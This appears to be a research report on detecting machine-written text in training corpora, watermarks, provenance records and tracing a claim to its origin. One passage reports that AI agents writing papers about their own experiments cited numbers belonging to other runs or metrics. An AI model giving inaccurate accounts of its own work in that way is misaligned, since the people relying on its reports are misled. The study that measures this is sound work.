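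| Version of the text | Attribution accuracy, word-based classifier | Attribution accuracy, neural classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Translated into another language and back | 96.7% | 78.7% |
| Paraphrased | 53.1% | 54.7% |
| Rewritten to hide its source | 46.9% | 48.9% |
| Rewritten in the style of company filings | 29.0% | 9.4% |

Random guessing among seven models would get about 14%. Classifiers trained on examples of these rewrites were more than 99% accurate, but training them this way requires knowing in advance how people will rewrite the text. Letting a classifier abstain when unsure didn't fully solve the problem either, because it still named a single wrong source 41% of the time for the passages in the style of company filings.

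In Armstrong's tests, a classifier still distinguished human from machine text almost perfectly after every rewrite, with an AUROC above 0.9999. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, so chance is 0.5. But the machine texts were summaries, while the human texts were paragraphs from company filings, so the classifier could partly have learned to tell summaries from filings.

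A model also did all the rewriting, so the test doesn't cover people who put a chatbot's claims into their own words.

### Whether selecting by source improves training

Armstrong also tested whether information about sources helps choose better training text. He had a 3-billion-parameter model write 160 passages, used a selection rule to keep 80, and trained the model on those. The new model then wrote the next 160. He repeated this for three rounds and measured the model's perplexity on human-written paragraphs, where a higher value means worse predictions.

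The provenance rule kept the passages whose source the classifier identified with the least confidence, meaning those with the weakest signature of any known model. A second rule kept the passages that were most predictable to a separate language model. Perplexity rose by an average of 7.37 points per round with the provenance rule, 7.54 with the second rule, and 7.39 with random selection, so the provenance rule had no visible advantage over choosing passages at random.

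The difference between the two main rules was far from statistically significant (p = 0.746), but that doesn't show they work equally well. With only five runs per rule, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.5 points per round. The experiment also didn't compare human with machine text, because the model had written every passage the rules could choose from, and it didn't measure whether the models learned false claims. It does show that a classifier can be very good at identifying sources even when its confidence isn't a good guide to which texts to keep.

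### As models come to write like people

If a language model wrote exactly as people do, no detector could tell its text from theirs. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) turns this observation into a theorem. The theorem uses the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a human-written text is in the set and the probability that a machine-written text is. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

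For even the best possible detector, in the form given in *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024):

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a total variation (TV) distance of 0.9, the limit is 0.995, so a nearly perfect detector is possible. At 0.5 the limit is 0.875, and at 0.1 it is 0.595, barely better than chance. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) gives the minimum error rate as (1 − TV)/2 when human and machine texts are equally common, which is 5%, 25% and 45% for the same three distances.

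*Uncertainty in Authorship* argues that detection will work only temporarily, because language models are trained to match human text. That is the goal of pretraining, but developers then train chatbots to give answers that users like, which need not resemble what people write. Epoch AI's results suggest that ordinary chatbot prose was still far from human writing in 2026 and that the gap narrows when a chatbot imitates an author. A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the developer adds, could keep the gap large even for a model that writes very well.

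Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that small differences add up. As long as the distance between human and machine text isn't exactly zero, a detector with enough independent samples from the same source can identify that source as reliably as one likes. Suppose a feature appears in 50% of human sentences and 60% of machine sentences, and nothing else distinguishes them. The best detector is right 55% of the time with one sentence, about 84% with 100 sentences, and about 99% with 500.

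Corpus builders can often use this, because they have hundreds of pages from the same site. But the pages may not all come from one kind of author. A local paper might publish one reporter who uses a chatbot and another who doesn't, and pooling their articles reveals little about either. The samples also have to be independent. If a site's template triggers the detector by mistake, another 500 pages with that template will produce the same error.

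Some passages of machine text are indistinguishable from human writing. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) accounts for such passages and shows that a detector needs the fewest sentences when the text has none. In the example above, if half of the model's sentences were human-like, the feature would appear in 55% of machine sentences instead of 60%, and a detector would need roughly four times as many sentences for the same accuracy.

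### Scoring a whole batch

*SynthSentry*, published in September 2026, applies the idea of pooling to corpora whose origin nobody recorded. Instead of judging individual pages, it scores a batch of documents by how much it differs from text written before language models were common. It doesn't need access to the model that generated the suspect text, or any examples labelled as machine-written. It uses three measurements:

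- **Vocabulary:** the number of distinct words relative to the total, which the method expects to fall in machine text.
- **Rare phrases:** how quickly the frequency of word sequences drops from common to rare ones, since models tend to underuse rare ones.
- **Disagreement:** how much three small language models differ in how predictable they find each document. Earlier work on detectors suggests that they differ less on machine text.

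The method averages each measurement over the batch after trimming extreme values, and combines them in a single score:

s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

The vector f contains the batch's three measurements, μ contains their averages in the older reference text, and Σ describes how they vary and move together in that text. With only one measurement, s would be the number of standard deviations from the reference average. Σ keeps two measurements that usually move together from counting twice. But the score doesn't distinguish values above the average from values below it, so a batch with an unusually rich vocabulary could also look suspicious.

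In the main test, the researchers mixed clean sentences with repetitive ones in known proportions. The score ranked the 36 resulting corpora almost in the right order, with a correlation of 0.930, but vocabulary alone did better, at 0.969. This is unsurprising because the researchers wrote the repetitive sentences by hand, and such text is easy to spot from its vocabulary. When they used text from four small language models instead, the AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.97, but each comparison involved only 12 clean and 12 generated documents.

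The researchers aimed for a false positive rate of 5%, but a simple method of setting the cutoff wrongly flagged 21% of legal, clinical and encyclopedic texts. Setting the cutoff with a separate pool of 100 clean documents brought the rate to between 4% and 7% in every field. Apart from computer code, though, these texts came from templates and were much more uniform than real ones.

They also tested whether removing suspicious batches would help a model learn. They hid eight invented facts among 37 small batches, most of which were machine-written or repetitive, and trained a small model on what remained after different amounts of pruning. Without pruning, the model learned seven or eight of the facts, so pruning had little room to help. When they removed three-quarters of the batches, recall fell to between five and six facts on average, because they were also deleting documents that contained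 the facts.

SynthSentry is closer to a proposal than to a proven tool. It works only in English and needs a suitable sample of older text for each field. The researchers haven't compared it with the scores of a detector such as Binoculars, averaged over many documents. They also haven't tested it on text from several generations of models trained on one another's output, which is the problem it is meant to address. On a single processor core, the three models took between 155 and 294 days per billion tokens, and Olmo 3's corpus has 5,930 billion tokens. Graphics processors would be much faster, but the researchers had none.

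### When the detector is right about every page

In the earlier example, three pages give the correct opening year for a bridge, 1932, and nine repeat a chatbot's mistaken 1934. Suppose people wrote five of the nine wrong pages in their own words, and a model wrote the other four, along with two of the three correct pages, which summarize the city archive. A perfect detector would flag six pages, four wrong and two right. Removing them would leave one page with the correct year and five with the wrong one, so the share of correct pages would fall from 25% to 17%.

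Although the two summaries added no independent evidence, removing them makes the model less likely to learn the right year. If people had written all three correct pages, removing the machine-written pages would have raised the correct share to 38%, and if a model had written all nine wrong ones, only the correct year, 1932, would have remained. The detector classifies every page correctly in each case. How much it helps depends on how often people, rather than models, repeat a chatbot's mistakes, and none of the web surveys measured that.

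## Recording where a text came from

Detectors use a page's style to infer who wrote it. A record made when the text was written or collected can be much better evidence, if it reaches the people who build the corpus. A pipeline could read watermarks hidden in the wording, signed metadata attached to files, visible labels, and the dates when crawlers and archives saved a page.

### How a text watermark works

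A model often has several acceptable next words. "The weather today was cold and" could continue with "grey" or "overcast", and the model normally picks between them using a random number. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a watermark that replaces this random number with one computed from a secret key and the few preceding words. The choice still looks random to a reader, but anyone with the key can repeat the computation and check whether the words match it more often than they would by chance. The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

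SynthID-Text chooses each token by a tournament. In its simplest form, with one round:

1. The model draws two candidates from its usual probabilities.
2. A function of the key, the preceding tokens and the candidate gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1.
3. The candidate with the higher score wins, and a coin toss settles ties.

In ordinary text, about half the tokens score 1. In watermarked text, the expected share is

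1/2 + (1 − C)/4

where C is the probability that both draws produce the same token. If "grey" and "overcast" each have a 50% chance, C is 0.5 and the share rises to 62.5%. If one word is almost certain, C is close to 1 and the watermark leaves no trace.

To test a text of T tokens, a detector computes the share that score 1 and converts it to a distance from chance:

z = (share − 0.5) × 2√T

Limiting false alarms to about one in 10,000 requires a z-score of roughly 3.7. At a share of 62.5%, a typical text reaches this score after about 220 tokens. If C averages 0.9, the share is only 52.5% and detection takes about 5,500 tokens. The full method runs many rounds for each token, so it needs less text, but predictable words still add little evidence.

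Watermarks are less useful for tracing facts, because factual passages tend to be predictable and so leave little room for a watermark. Anthropic gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, where the only suitable next word is "Mathematica". A made-up year may leave more room, since the model is less sure of it, but a year is only one or two tokens long.

Editing weakens the signal quickly. If each score depends on a token and the four before it, replacing one token in ten at random leaves about 59% of the scores unaffected, and the detector needs roughly three times as much text. If three in ten are replaced, 17% are unaffected and it needs about 35 times as much. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that heavy editing, paraphrase, translation or mixing with other writing can make the mark undetectable, while copying and pasting leaves it intact. Neither of the company's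 explanations gives detection rates after editing.

A positive result means that Claude was probably involved, but doesn't distinguish text it wrote from text it heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press officer who uses Claude to clean up or translate a human draft could add an AI signature to the result. Every claim in that text might still come from people. But a journalist who reads an invented year in a Claude answer and types it into an article leaves no watermark.

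Corpus builders also can't easily run the test. Anthropic's private preview offers the detector to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to some businesses that need to check their own Claude output. Anthropic doesn't mention developers who want to filter training data. Other companies use other keys, so a pipeline would have to submit every document to every company's detector. Anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own computers controls the step that chooses words, so they can leave the watermark out.

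### Signed metadata and visible labels

C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is an open standard for attaching a history to a file. Software that creates or edits the file records what it did, adds a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents), and signs the result with a private key. Anyone can verify who signed it and whether the contents have changed since. Camera makers and photo editors use the standard, and Anthropic attaches these records to images and other supported files that Claude produces.

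A valid signature is stronger evidence than a detector's score, but it shows only who signed the file and what they declared. A file with a valid record can still contain a year that a chatbot invented. Converting a file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can strip the record, and text extraction discards it by design. Even if a pipeline kept the signature, it would not match the extracted text, because it covers the original file. A developer who wanted to use C2PA would have to verify each file before extraction and store the result separately.

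A visible notice such as "written with AI" needs no special software. It survives extraction if it is in the main text, but an extractor may misclassify it as clutter and remove it along with the menus. People who quote a text rarely copy the notice.

| Record | After copy and paste | After paraphrase | After text extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | Intact | Weak or gone | Intact |
| Signed metadata | Gone | Gone | Gone unless saved first |
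| Visible notice | Gone unless copied too | Usually gone | Depends on where it stands |
| Crawl date | The copy gets its own date | The new page gets its own date | Kept in a separate field |

### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. Text generated before August 2026 needs no mark, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*, so years of chatbot text will stay on the web unmarked.

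The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains how companies can comply. Signing it is voluntary, and the Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026. Text inside a PDF, Word or HTML file must carry both signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text can't hold metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs neither. The threshold is 200 tokens, which is about 150 words according to a co-chair of the code cited by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. A chatbot's one-sentence answer can therefore give the wrong year for a bridge's opening and carry no mark.

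The code says that marks should withstand changes such as paraphrasing and repeated translation, as far as technically feasible. It also lets companies restrict access to detectors for plain text, because these are less reliable. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together in some way. One option is a public signpost in the text that shows which company's detector to use, so that a pipeline would not have to try them all.

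The code also allows companies to log their systems' text output and let people check whether a passage came from it. Such a log could establish authorship and would also contain the invented year itself. But logging is optional, raises privacy problems, and wouldn't show whether a particular journalist had seen the answer.

Article 50 also requires organizations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest to disclose that the text is AI-generated. The Commission explains that this duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Newspapers that edit their chatbot-written articles therefore don't have to label them, and these are the pages a Wikipedia editor is most likely to cite.

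China's labelling measures, which the Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies issued, have applied since 1 September 2025. They rely more on visible labels. The provider of a text-generating service has to put a notice at the beginning, end or a suitable point in between, or display one in the interface around the text. Files must also carry metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated, names its provider and gives its reference number. The measures encourage watermarks without requiring them.

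Chinese platforms must also check uploaded files for this metadata. They tell readers that content is AI-generated if they find the metadata, that it may be if the user declares it, and that it is suspected to be if they find other traces. Users can ask a provider for output without the visible notice, but the provider must then keep a log for at least six months. A crawler that collects Chinese pages may therefore find some notices in the text itself, but a later writer can still restate the claim without one.

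California's AI transparency law, which took effect the same week as the European duty, covers images, video and audio but not text, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

### What a date can prove

The date is the only one of these records that pipelines already have for every crawled page. Crawlers record when they fetched each page, and the Internet Archive does the same for the copies it saves. The text appeared no later than this date, but a page first crawled in 2025 may have been online since 2015.

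The publisher's date is weaker evidence. Some site templates print today's date, a redesign can reset the dates of old articles, and publishers sometimes refresh a date to make a page look current. Software can also pick up the wrong date, such as one from an event listing next to the article. Even a correct date applies to the page, not to each sentence on it, so an article from 2019 may contain a detail that somebody added in 2024.

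A dated copy from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 is good evidence that a claim in it didn't start with a chatbot. If an archived page from June 2021 says that a bridge opened in 1934, people were giving that year before chatbots came into mass use. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a few publishers used earlier models such as GPT-3, but the chance that a model wrote an ordinary page is small. The copy must contain the specific sentence, since it could have been added to the page later.

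An old copy of a claim doesn't show that the claim is true. Hundreds of websites called the coati a Brazilian aardvark long before chatbots could answer questions about it. The lack of an old copy is also only weak evidence against a claim, because archives miss many pages and a 2021 crawl can't contain the opening date of a bridge that opened in 2025. If a developer accepted only claims with a copy from before late 2022, the training data would contain no information about later events, and this gap would grow every year.

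Pipelines could make better use of the dates they have. The Olmo team, for example, kept the newest page from each cluster of near-copies but could also have stored the cluster's earliest crawl date, which the deduplication step had already read. But near-copies may differ in the detail that matters, such as a year given as 1932 in one version of an article and 1934 in another. The pipeline would therefore have to record the earliest date for each sentence rather than each cluster, which requires storing and comparing far more data.

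### A record for each document

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published PROV, a general vocabulary for such records. An entity is a thing, such as a page or a dataset. An activity is something that happens to entities over time, such as a crawl. An agent is a person, organization or program responsible for either. Relations between these record, for example, that one entity was derived from another or that an activity was associated with an agent. *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (Vitali and Pasqual, 2026) describes PROV-O, the version for linked data, as the most widely adopted model of provenance.

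Here is a minimal record for an invented case. A newspaper article gives a bridge's opening year as 1934, and a developer has a small model rewrite the article as a list of questions and answers.

| PROV term | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entity A | "Town bridge turns 90", the article as crawled |
| A was attributed to (agent) | A regional newspaper |
| A was generated by (activity) | Crawl of 14 March 2026 |
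| Extra details for A | Stated date 2 February 2024, unconfirmed; no signed metadata; watermark not tested |
| Entity B | The same article as questions and answers |
| B was derived from (entity) | A |
| B was generated by (activity) | Rephrasing run of 2 June 2026, with the prompt stored |
| The run was associated with (agents) | A model with 1.7 billion parameters; the developer's data team |
| Primary source for the year | Unknown |

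The pipeline could automatically fill in every row except the last. The reporter may have taken 1934 from the city archive or from a chatbot, and nothing in the crawl shows which. PROV has a relation for primary sources, so the difficulty is finding out what to enter.

Even a complete record of a claim's origin would not show whether the claim is true. Vitali and Pasqual point out that "according to X" and the statement that follows it can each be true or false regardless of the other. Archbishop Ussher did say that the Earth was created in 4004 BC, so a record attributing that date to him is correct even though the date is false. Vitali and Pasqual propose distinguishing sources that prove a statement from those that only believe or suppose it, and have built a prototype that uses such distinctions in automated reasoning. The prototype works on databases of separate statements, which a corpus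 builder would first have to extract from billions of pages.

### When developers rewrite pages on purpose

Developers know exactly where machine-written text comes from when they generate it themselves. Good web text is running short, so many now have a model rewrite crawled pages and train on the results. The first concern with these rewritten pages is whether the model changed the facts.

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *RePro*, trained small models to rewrite pages faithfully, using reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Their score, or reward, is

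r = 3 × quality + meaning + structure + length

The quality term is the rewrite's gain over the original, as judged by another model on a scale with a maximum of 5. The other three terms reward faithfulness, and each is 1 if the rewrite passes and 0 if it fails. The meaning term requires a score of at least 0.65 on BERTScore, which compares the two texts through numerical representations of their words in context. The structure term requires the rewrite to keep the original format, such as headings or a forum thread. The length term requires it to be at most 1.25 times as long as the original.

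In a check of 30,000 pages, RePro's rewrites kept 95% of the originals' key points. They omitted up to 92% fewer key points than rewrites from two earlier methods that used only prompts. Models trained on equal parts original and rewritten text scored better on 22 benchmarks than models trained only on originals, by 14.5% at 400 million parameters and 3.7% at 2.8 billion. Without the faithfulness rewards, the smaller model lost most of its gain, so faithfulness also helped benchmark performance.

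These measures don't detect every error that matters for circular sourcing. Changing 1932 to 1934 in a long article would barely change its BERTScore, so the reward probably can't detect the error. The key-point check should detect the changed year, but it starts from the original's contents, so it may miss a false sentence that the rewriting model adds.

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared prompts, rewriting models and source texts on a larger scale. In most experiments, they trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on half rewritten and half original text and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks.

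| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| DCLM, the best ordinary web corpus tested | 13.8 |
| Half originals, half rewritten as tutorials | 14.3 |
| Half originals, half rewritten as FAQs | 14.5 |
| Half originals, half rewritten as tables | 14.8 |
| Half originals, half rewritten as math problems | 15.3 |

The prompt made the most difference. Making the rewriting model larger than about a billion parameters helped little, and a 27-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than a 1-billion one on the math prompt. Original text was still needed, since tutorials alone scored only 12.3. The team then used SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, to build FinePhrase, an open dataset of 1.35 billion rewritten samples in the four formats.

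The study scored the trained models but didn't check whether the rewrites agreed with their sources, and one of its results suggests that higher scores don't always mean more faithful rewrites. Of 1,000 math rewrites by SmolLM2, only 68% had complete solutions, while a Qwen model of the same size followed the format every time. Training on SmolLM2's text still produced the better model, which the team attributes to the text's greater variety. So a developer who picks a rewriting model by the benchmark scores of the models trained on its text could pick one that makes more mistakes. The math format can also lead to invented details, because turning a news story into a word problem often requires numbers that the story doesn't contain.

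In one method, a model writes questions and answers based on a page. Yu and Xiong suspect that much of the method's benefit comes from facts the model had already learned. If so, the model's claims enter the corpus as if they came from the page.

### Counting the original and the rewrite

Even a faithful rewrite is a copy and adds no evidence, yet developers often train on both the rewrite and the original. About 36% of RePro's selected rewrites came from pages whose originals were also good enough for the training mix. Yu and Xiong also tried selecting rewrites only of pages that the quality filter had rejected. This avoided the duplication and kept 77% of the improvement, which means that much of the benefit doesn't depend on counting a page twice. However, this selection also brings claims from rejected pages back into the training data, in better prose.

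Rewriting pages in FinePhrase's four formats makes the problem larger. In the bridge example, three pages give the year as 1932 and nine repeat a chatbot's 1934. If a developer keeps all twelve and adds four rewrites of each, 15 documents give 1932 and 45 give 1934. The share with the correct year is still 25%, but the wrong year now appears in 45 training documents instead of nine. If the developer rewrites only the nine news articles and not the three terse pages based on the city archive, the correct share falls to 3 in 48, or about 6%. The rewrites may also be unusually effective at teaching a model the claim, because they present it in several kinds of document, which helped models apply implanted claims in experiments by Slocum and colleagues.

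A pipeline can easily record which original each rewrite came from, because it has both texts when it makes the rewrite. A 32-byte identifier for each of FinePhrase's 1.35 billion samples would take about 43 gigabytes, or roughly 2% of the space the text needs. The link is lost if the team exports only the text, if a later user merges the dataset with another that numbers its pages differently, or if somebody posts the rewrites online and a crawler collects them as new pages. Deduplication can't restore the link, because an FAQ and the article it was based on share too few phrases.

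A developer who keeps the link can treat the article and its four rewrites as one source. Otherwise they look like five separate sources, which is citogenesis occurring entirely within one company. The link goes back only as far as the newspaper, though, and if the reporter got the year from a chatbot, the article shouldn't count as a source for it at all.

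## Tracing a claim back to its earliest source

No crawler could fill in the last row of the provenance record for the invented bridge article, which called for the primary source for the year. To fill it in, someone has to find the other texts that make the same claim, work out which came first, and look for the source of its claim. Ben Zimmer did this by hand for "fluffle". Researchers have automated parts of the work, but no known system does all of it for a pretraining corpus.

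In *Who said it, and Why?*, Zhang, Ives and Roth (2020) gave the first formal definition of the output of such a search, which they call a claim provenance graph. Each node pairs a source with its statement. An arrow from one node to another means that the first statement influenced the second, and the arrow's label records how. The later statement may repeat the earlier one exactly, paraphrase it, follow from it logically, or react to it, for instance by contradicting it.

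The graph has no loops by definition, so each dated version of a page gets its own node, which turns circular sourcing into a chain. For the Brazilian aardvark, the chain starts at its root, the 2008 edit to the Wikipedia article, then runs to a 2010 newspaper article and on to a later version of the Wikipedia article that cites the newspaper. A pipeline that stores only the latest version of each page can't reconstruct this chain.

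Zhang and colleagues also tested whether finding the roots helps. They took 495 questions from FactCheck.org, collected the top ten Google results for each, and used a vote among the sources to decide whether the claim was true. The verdicts were more accurate when they counted only the roots than when they counted every article.

### Five steps

| Step | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
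| 1. Split | A document | Single checkable claims that make sense on their own | A claim loses context and changes meaning |
| 2. Match | Claims from all documents | Groups of claims that state the same thing | Reworded claims stay apart, or different claims with the same number end up together |
| 3. Date | A group | Its members in order of their earliest known copy | A wrong or missing date puts a copy before its source |
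| 4. Follow citations and links | The ordered group | A graph with one or more roots | The writer didn't name the source |
| 5. Classify | Each root | Human record, model output or unknown | A machine-written page passes for the origin of a claim that a person supplied |

Researchers have tested the first, second and fourth steps, mostly on collections far smaller than a training corpus.

### Splitting text into claims

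Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe Claimify, which prompts a language model in three stages. The first stage drops sentences with nothing checkable and removes opinions from the rest. The second works out what words such as "they" or "next year" refer to, and discards the sentence if readers probably couldn't agree on what they mean. The third writes out separate claims, with any context the model had to infer in square brackets.

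A claim can look complete even when it has lost context that limits its meaning. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles on which a guest, John Smith, supported government regulations. On its own, "John Smith supports government regulations" seems to cover healthcare and AI too, so a tracing system could match it with statements he never made.

Claimify was designed for fact-checking, where discarding an ambiguous sentence is the cautious choice. Discarding it is riskier when tracing a claim, because it may be the earliest copy. For example, a page about a bridge may say "It opened in 1934" and name the bridge only in the page title. If the extractor removes the title, the sentence no longer identifies the bridge, and the search misses the page.

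It is also unclear how finely to split a sentence into claims. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, but one could also extract "California exists". For circular sourcing, the useful unit is probably the smallest detail that somebody could have invented separately, such as a founding year.

### Matching different wordings

Existing tools can search a whole corpus for exact wording. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds the passages in a chatbot's answer that also occur word for word in the model's training data. It searches 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, and takes 4.46 seconds on average for an answer of about 450 tokens.

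The system is fast because it uses an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Looking up a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. If the phrase doesn't occur, the system can find the longest opening part that does by checking the entries on either side of where the phrase would have been. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches and retrieves up to ten documents for each. In one example, it found a sentence about the Space Needle and the 1962 World's Fair in the training data. For most such documents, a user can also look up the original web address.

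Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer or supports it. The search also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below a competing method on a 100-point scale for how high the true source ranks in the results. Each new name broke the match into short pieces that also appeared in many other files.

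Searching for the number alone has the opposite problem. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined numbers in papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only looked for the number anywhere accepted between 87% and 95% of these misattributed numbers. The check would be even less useful on a web corpus, which contains the year 1934 many millions of times.

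The team's own checker also compares the words around the number and tests whether nearby decoy numbers would have matched just as well. Human annotators agreed with 78 (92%) of the 85 claims it certified, but it certified only 23% of all the claims. A language model with the same evidence found more true matches but also accepted about three times as many wrong ones.

The most direct test of matching by meaning is a benchmark by Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TROVE*. A model gets a text, such as a summary, and the documents behind it. For each sentence it has to find the source sentences and name the relation to each:

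- **Quotation:** the sentence copies all or part of the source.
- **Compression:** it paraphrases or summarizes.
- **Inference:** it follows logically from the source.
- **Other:** anything else, including contradiction.

The team tested 11 models in two ways, first having the model read the documents directly and then having it read likely sentences picked out by search software. Results are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of all the right answers that it found.

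| Model | Overall, direct | Overall, with search | Finding sources, with search | Naming relations, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6 | 51.2 | 64.9 | 38.8 |
| GPT-4o | 44.9 | 49.0 | 62.7 | 36.9 |
| Kimi | 31.1 | 46.8 | 62.3 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 26.0 | 40.7 | 52.0 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.0 | 39.8 | 51.9 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.7 | 31.0 | 40.6 | 20.8 |

Even with search, about a quarter of the sentences GPT-4o picked were not sources, and it missed nearly half of the true sources. Some of these misses came from the search, which lost about 23% of the true sources before any model processed them. GPT-4o also drafted the annotations that people then corrected, which may inflate its score.

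These models are old, and current ones would surely do better. But the task was also easier than tracing a claim on the web. The source was always in the documents, and the texts contained no hallucinations, so the benchmark doesn't show whether a model can recognize that a claim has no source.

Inference was the hardest of the three main relations to label. With search, GPT-4o mislabeled 311 of 672 inferences as compression. Such errors matter for dates because people often restate them as ages. A 2024 headline that a bridge "turns 90" means the same as "opened in 1934", though the two phrases share no words or numbers.

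### Following citations to the root

Once the matches are sorted by date, the next step is to find whom each writer credits. Zhang and colleagues used a language model for this. They listed every person or organization that does something in the passage, and the model judged whether the passage implies that each one makes the claim. On 535 annotated documents, the method found 81% of the sources, and 72% of its answers were correct. Software then merged "New York Post", "NY Post" and nypost.com into one node.

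Their system finds only sources that the text mentions, and they left finding uncited sources for later work. A pipeline that also follows links would have to save them before text extraction, which adds little work compared with the rest of the procedure.

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests whether models notice that pages share a source when all the links back to it survive. It contains 100 pairs of five-page bundles about fictional subjects. The two bundles in each pair have the same neutral text and differ only in two citations, so that the pages rest on one origin in the first bundle and on two independent origins in the second. The researchers asked 12 models to name the origins and, separately, to answer a question from the pages.

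| Model | Named the shared origin correctly | Called the claim established, one origin | Called the claim established, two origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 100 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91 | 89 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 99 | 99 |

GPT-4.1 could find the shared origin in 91 of 100 cases, yet it called 89 of the claims established. A pipeline should therefore ask a model for a claim's earliest sources and store the answer, rather than ask whether the claim is well supported. In a further test on claims with a weak origin or solid records, Claude Opus labeled the evidence once, and four cheaper models answered from a short briefing and the label. They called all 384 solid claims established and none of the 400 weak ones. But when a deliberately poor labeler got the origin wrong, the cheaper models accepted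 the weak claim in 159 of 164 cases.

Every bundle contained all of its citations. Jiao and colleagues did not test missing ones, which are the normal case on the web.

### A false founding date

Here is the procedure on an invented case. The Tarnholm Brass Band held its first meeting in 1884, according to a minute book that nobody has scanned. A crawl contains four pages that give a different year:

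| Page | First seen | Wording | Stated source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Travel site, labeled as AI-written | 12 May 2024 | "The band was founded in 1871." | None |
| B. Local newspaper | 3 August 2024 | "The band, which dates back to 1871, plays on Sunday." | None |
| C. List of old brass bands | 20 January 2025 | "Still going strong after 154 years." | Link to B |
| D. Online encyclopedia | 6 June 2025 | "Established 1871." | Footnotes to B and C |

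Splitting should produce the same claim from every page, that the Tarnholm Brass Band was founded in 1871. Page C is the difficult one, because the software has to subtract 154 from 2025. Sorting by date puts A first, and the links supply three arrows. Nothing on the page connects A to B, so that arrow is a guess:

```
A  travel site   - - ? - ->  B  newspaper
B  newspaper     --------->  C  list
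B  newspaper     --------->  D  encyclopedia
C  list          --------->  D  encyclopedia
```

The encyclopedia has two footnotes, but both lead to the newspaper. The links therefore trace the four pages back to two roots, A and B. The label on A is good evidence that a model wrote the page, though a person might have given the model the year. The newspaper's reporter may have read A, asked a chatbot, or misheard the bandleader.

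The entry for 1871 should list root A as probably model output and root B as unknown, and note that no human records were found. These findings don't show that the date is false, but they are enough to stop counting the four pages as four confirmations.

### Asking an older model

Another test might settle whether a model invented the year. The first of these pages appeared in May 2024, so a model whose training data ended earlier can't have learned the year from them. A curator could ask such a model when the band was founded, without giving it search or documents, repeat the question in different wordings, and compare how often it answers 1871 with how often it gives nearby years. If 1871 stands out and no earlier record contains it, it becomes more likely that a model invented the year.

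This method is a proposal, and no published study is known to have used it to find out where claims on the web began. Jiao and colleagues ran a similar test as a side check. Claude Opus had written 100 of their fictional scenarios, and when they later asked it the questions without the pages, its answer matched the invented one in four cases. In three of these it had re-created its own invention, including the year 1483. Nineteen other models matched 11 times in 1,900 attempts, mostly because they happened to use the same common word.

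If these rates are accurate, a match is about seven times as likely from the model that invented the claim (4% against 0.6%). A match would then raise the chance that the claim came from a model from 50% to 87%. The ratio is based on only four matches, so it could easily be far off. The lack of a match would lower the chance only from 50% to 49%, since that model usually didn't repeat the claim either. The test may work better for mistakes that a chatbot makes repeatedly, which are also the most likely to reach the web through many people. Nobody seems to have measured this.

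The test fails for true claims that were in the model's training data. If the minute book's 1884 had been on a council website in 2016, an older model might well answer 1884 because it had trained on that page, and the match would then reflect a human record. Searching for earlier records can in principle catch such cases, but archives are incomplete. If the model trained on a book or a deleted page that the investigator can't find, the test may not distinguish the true claim from a model's invention.

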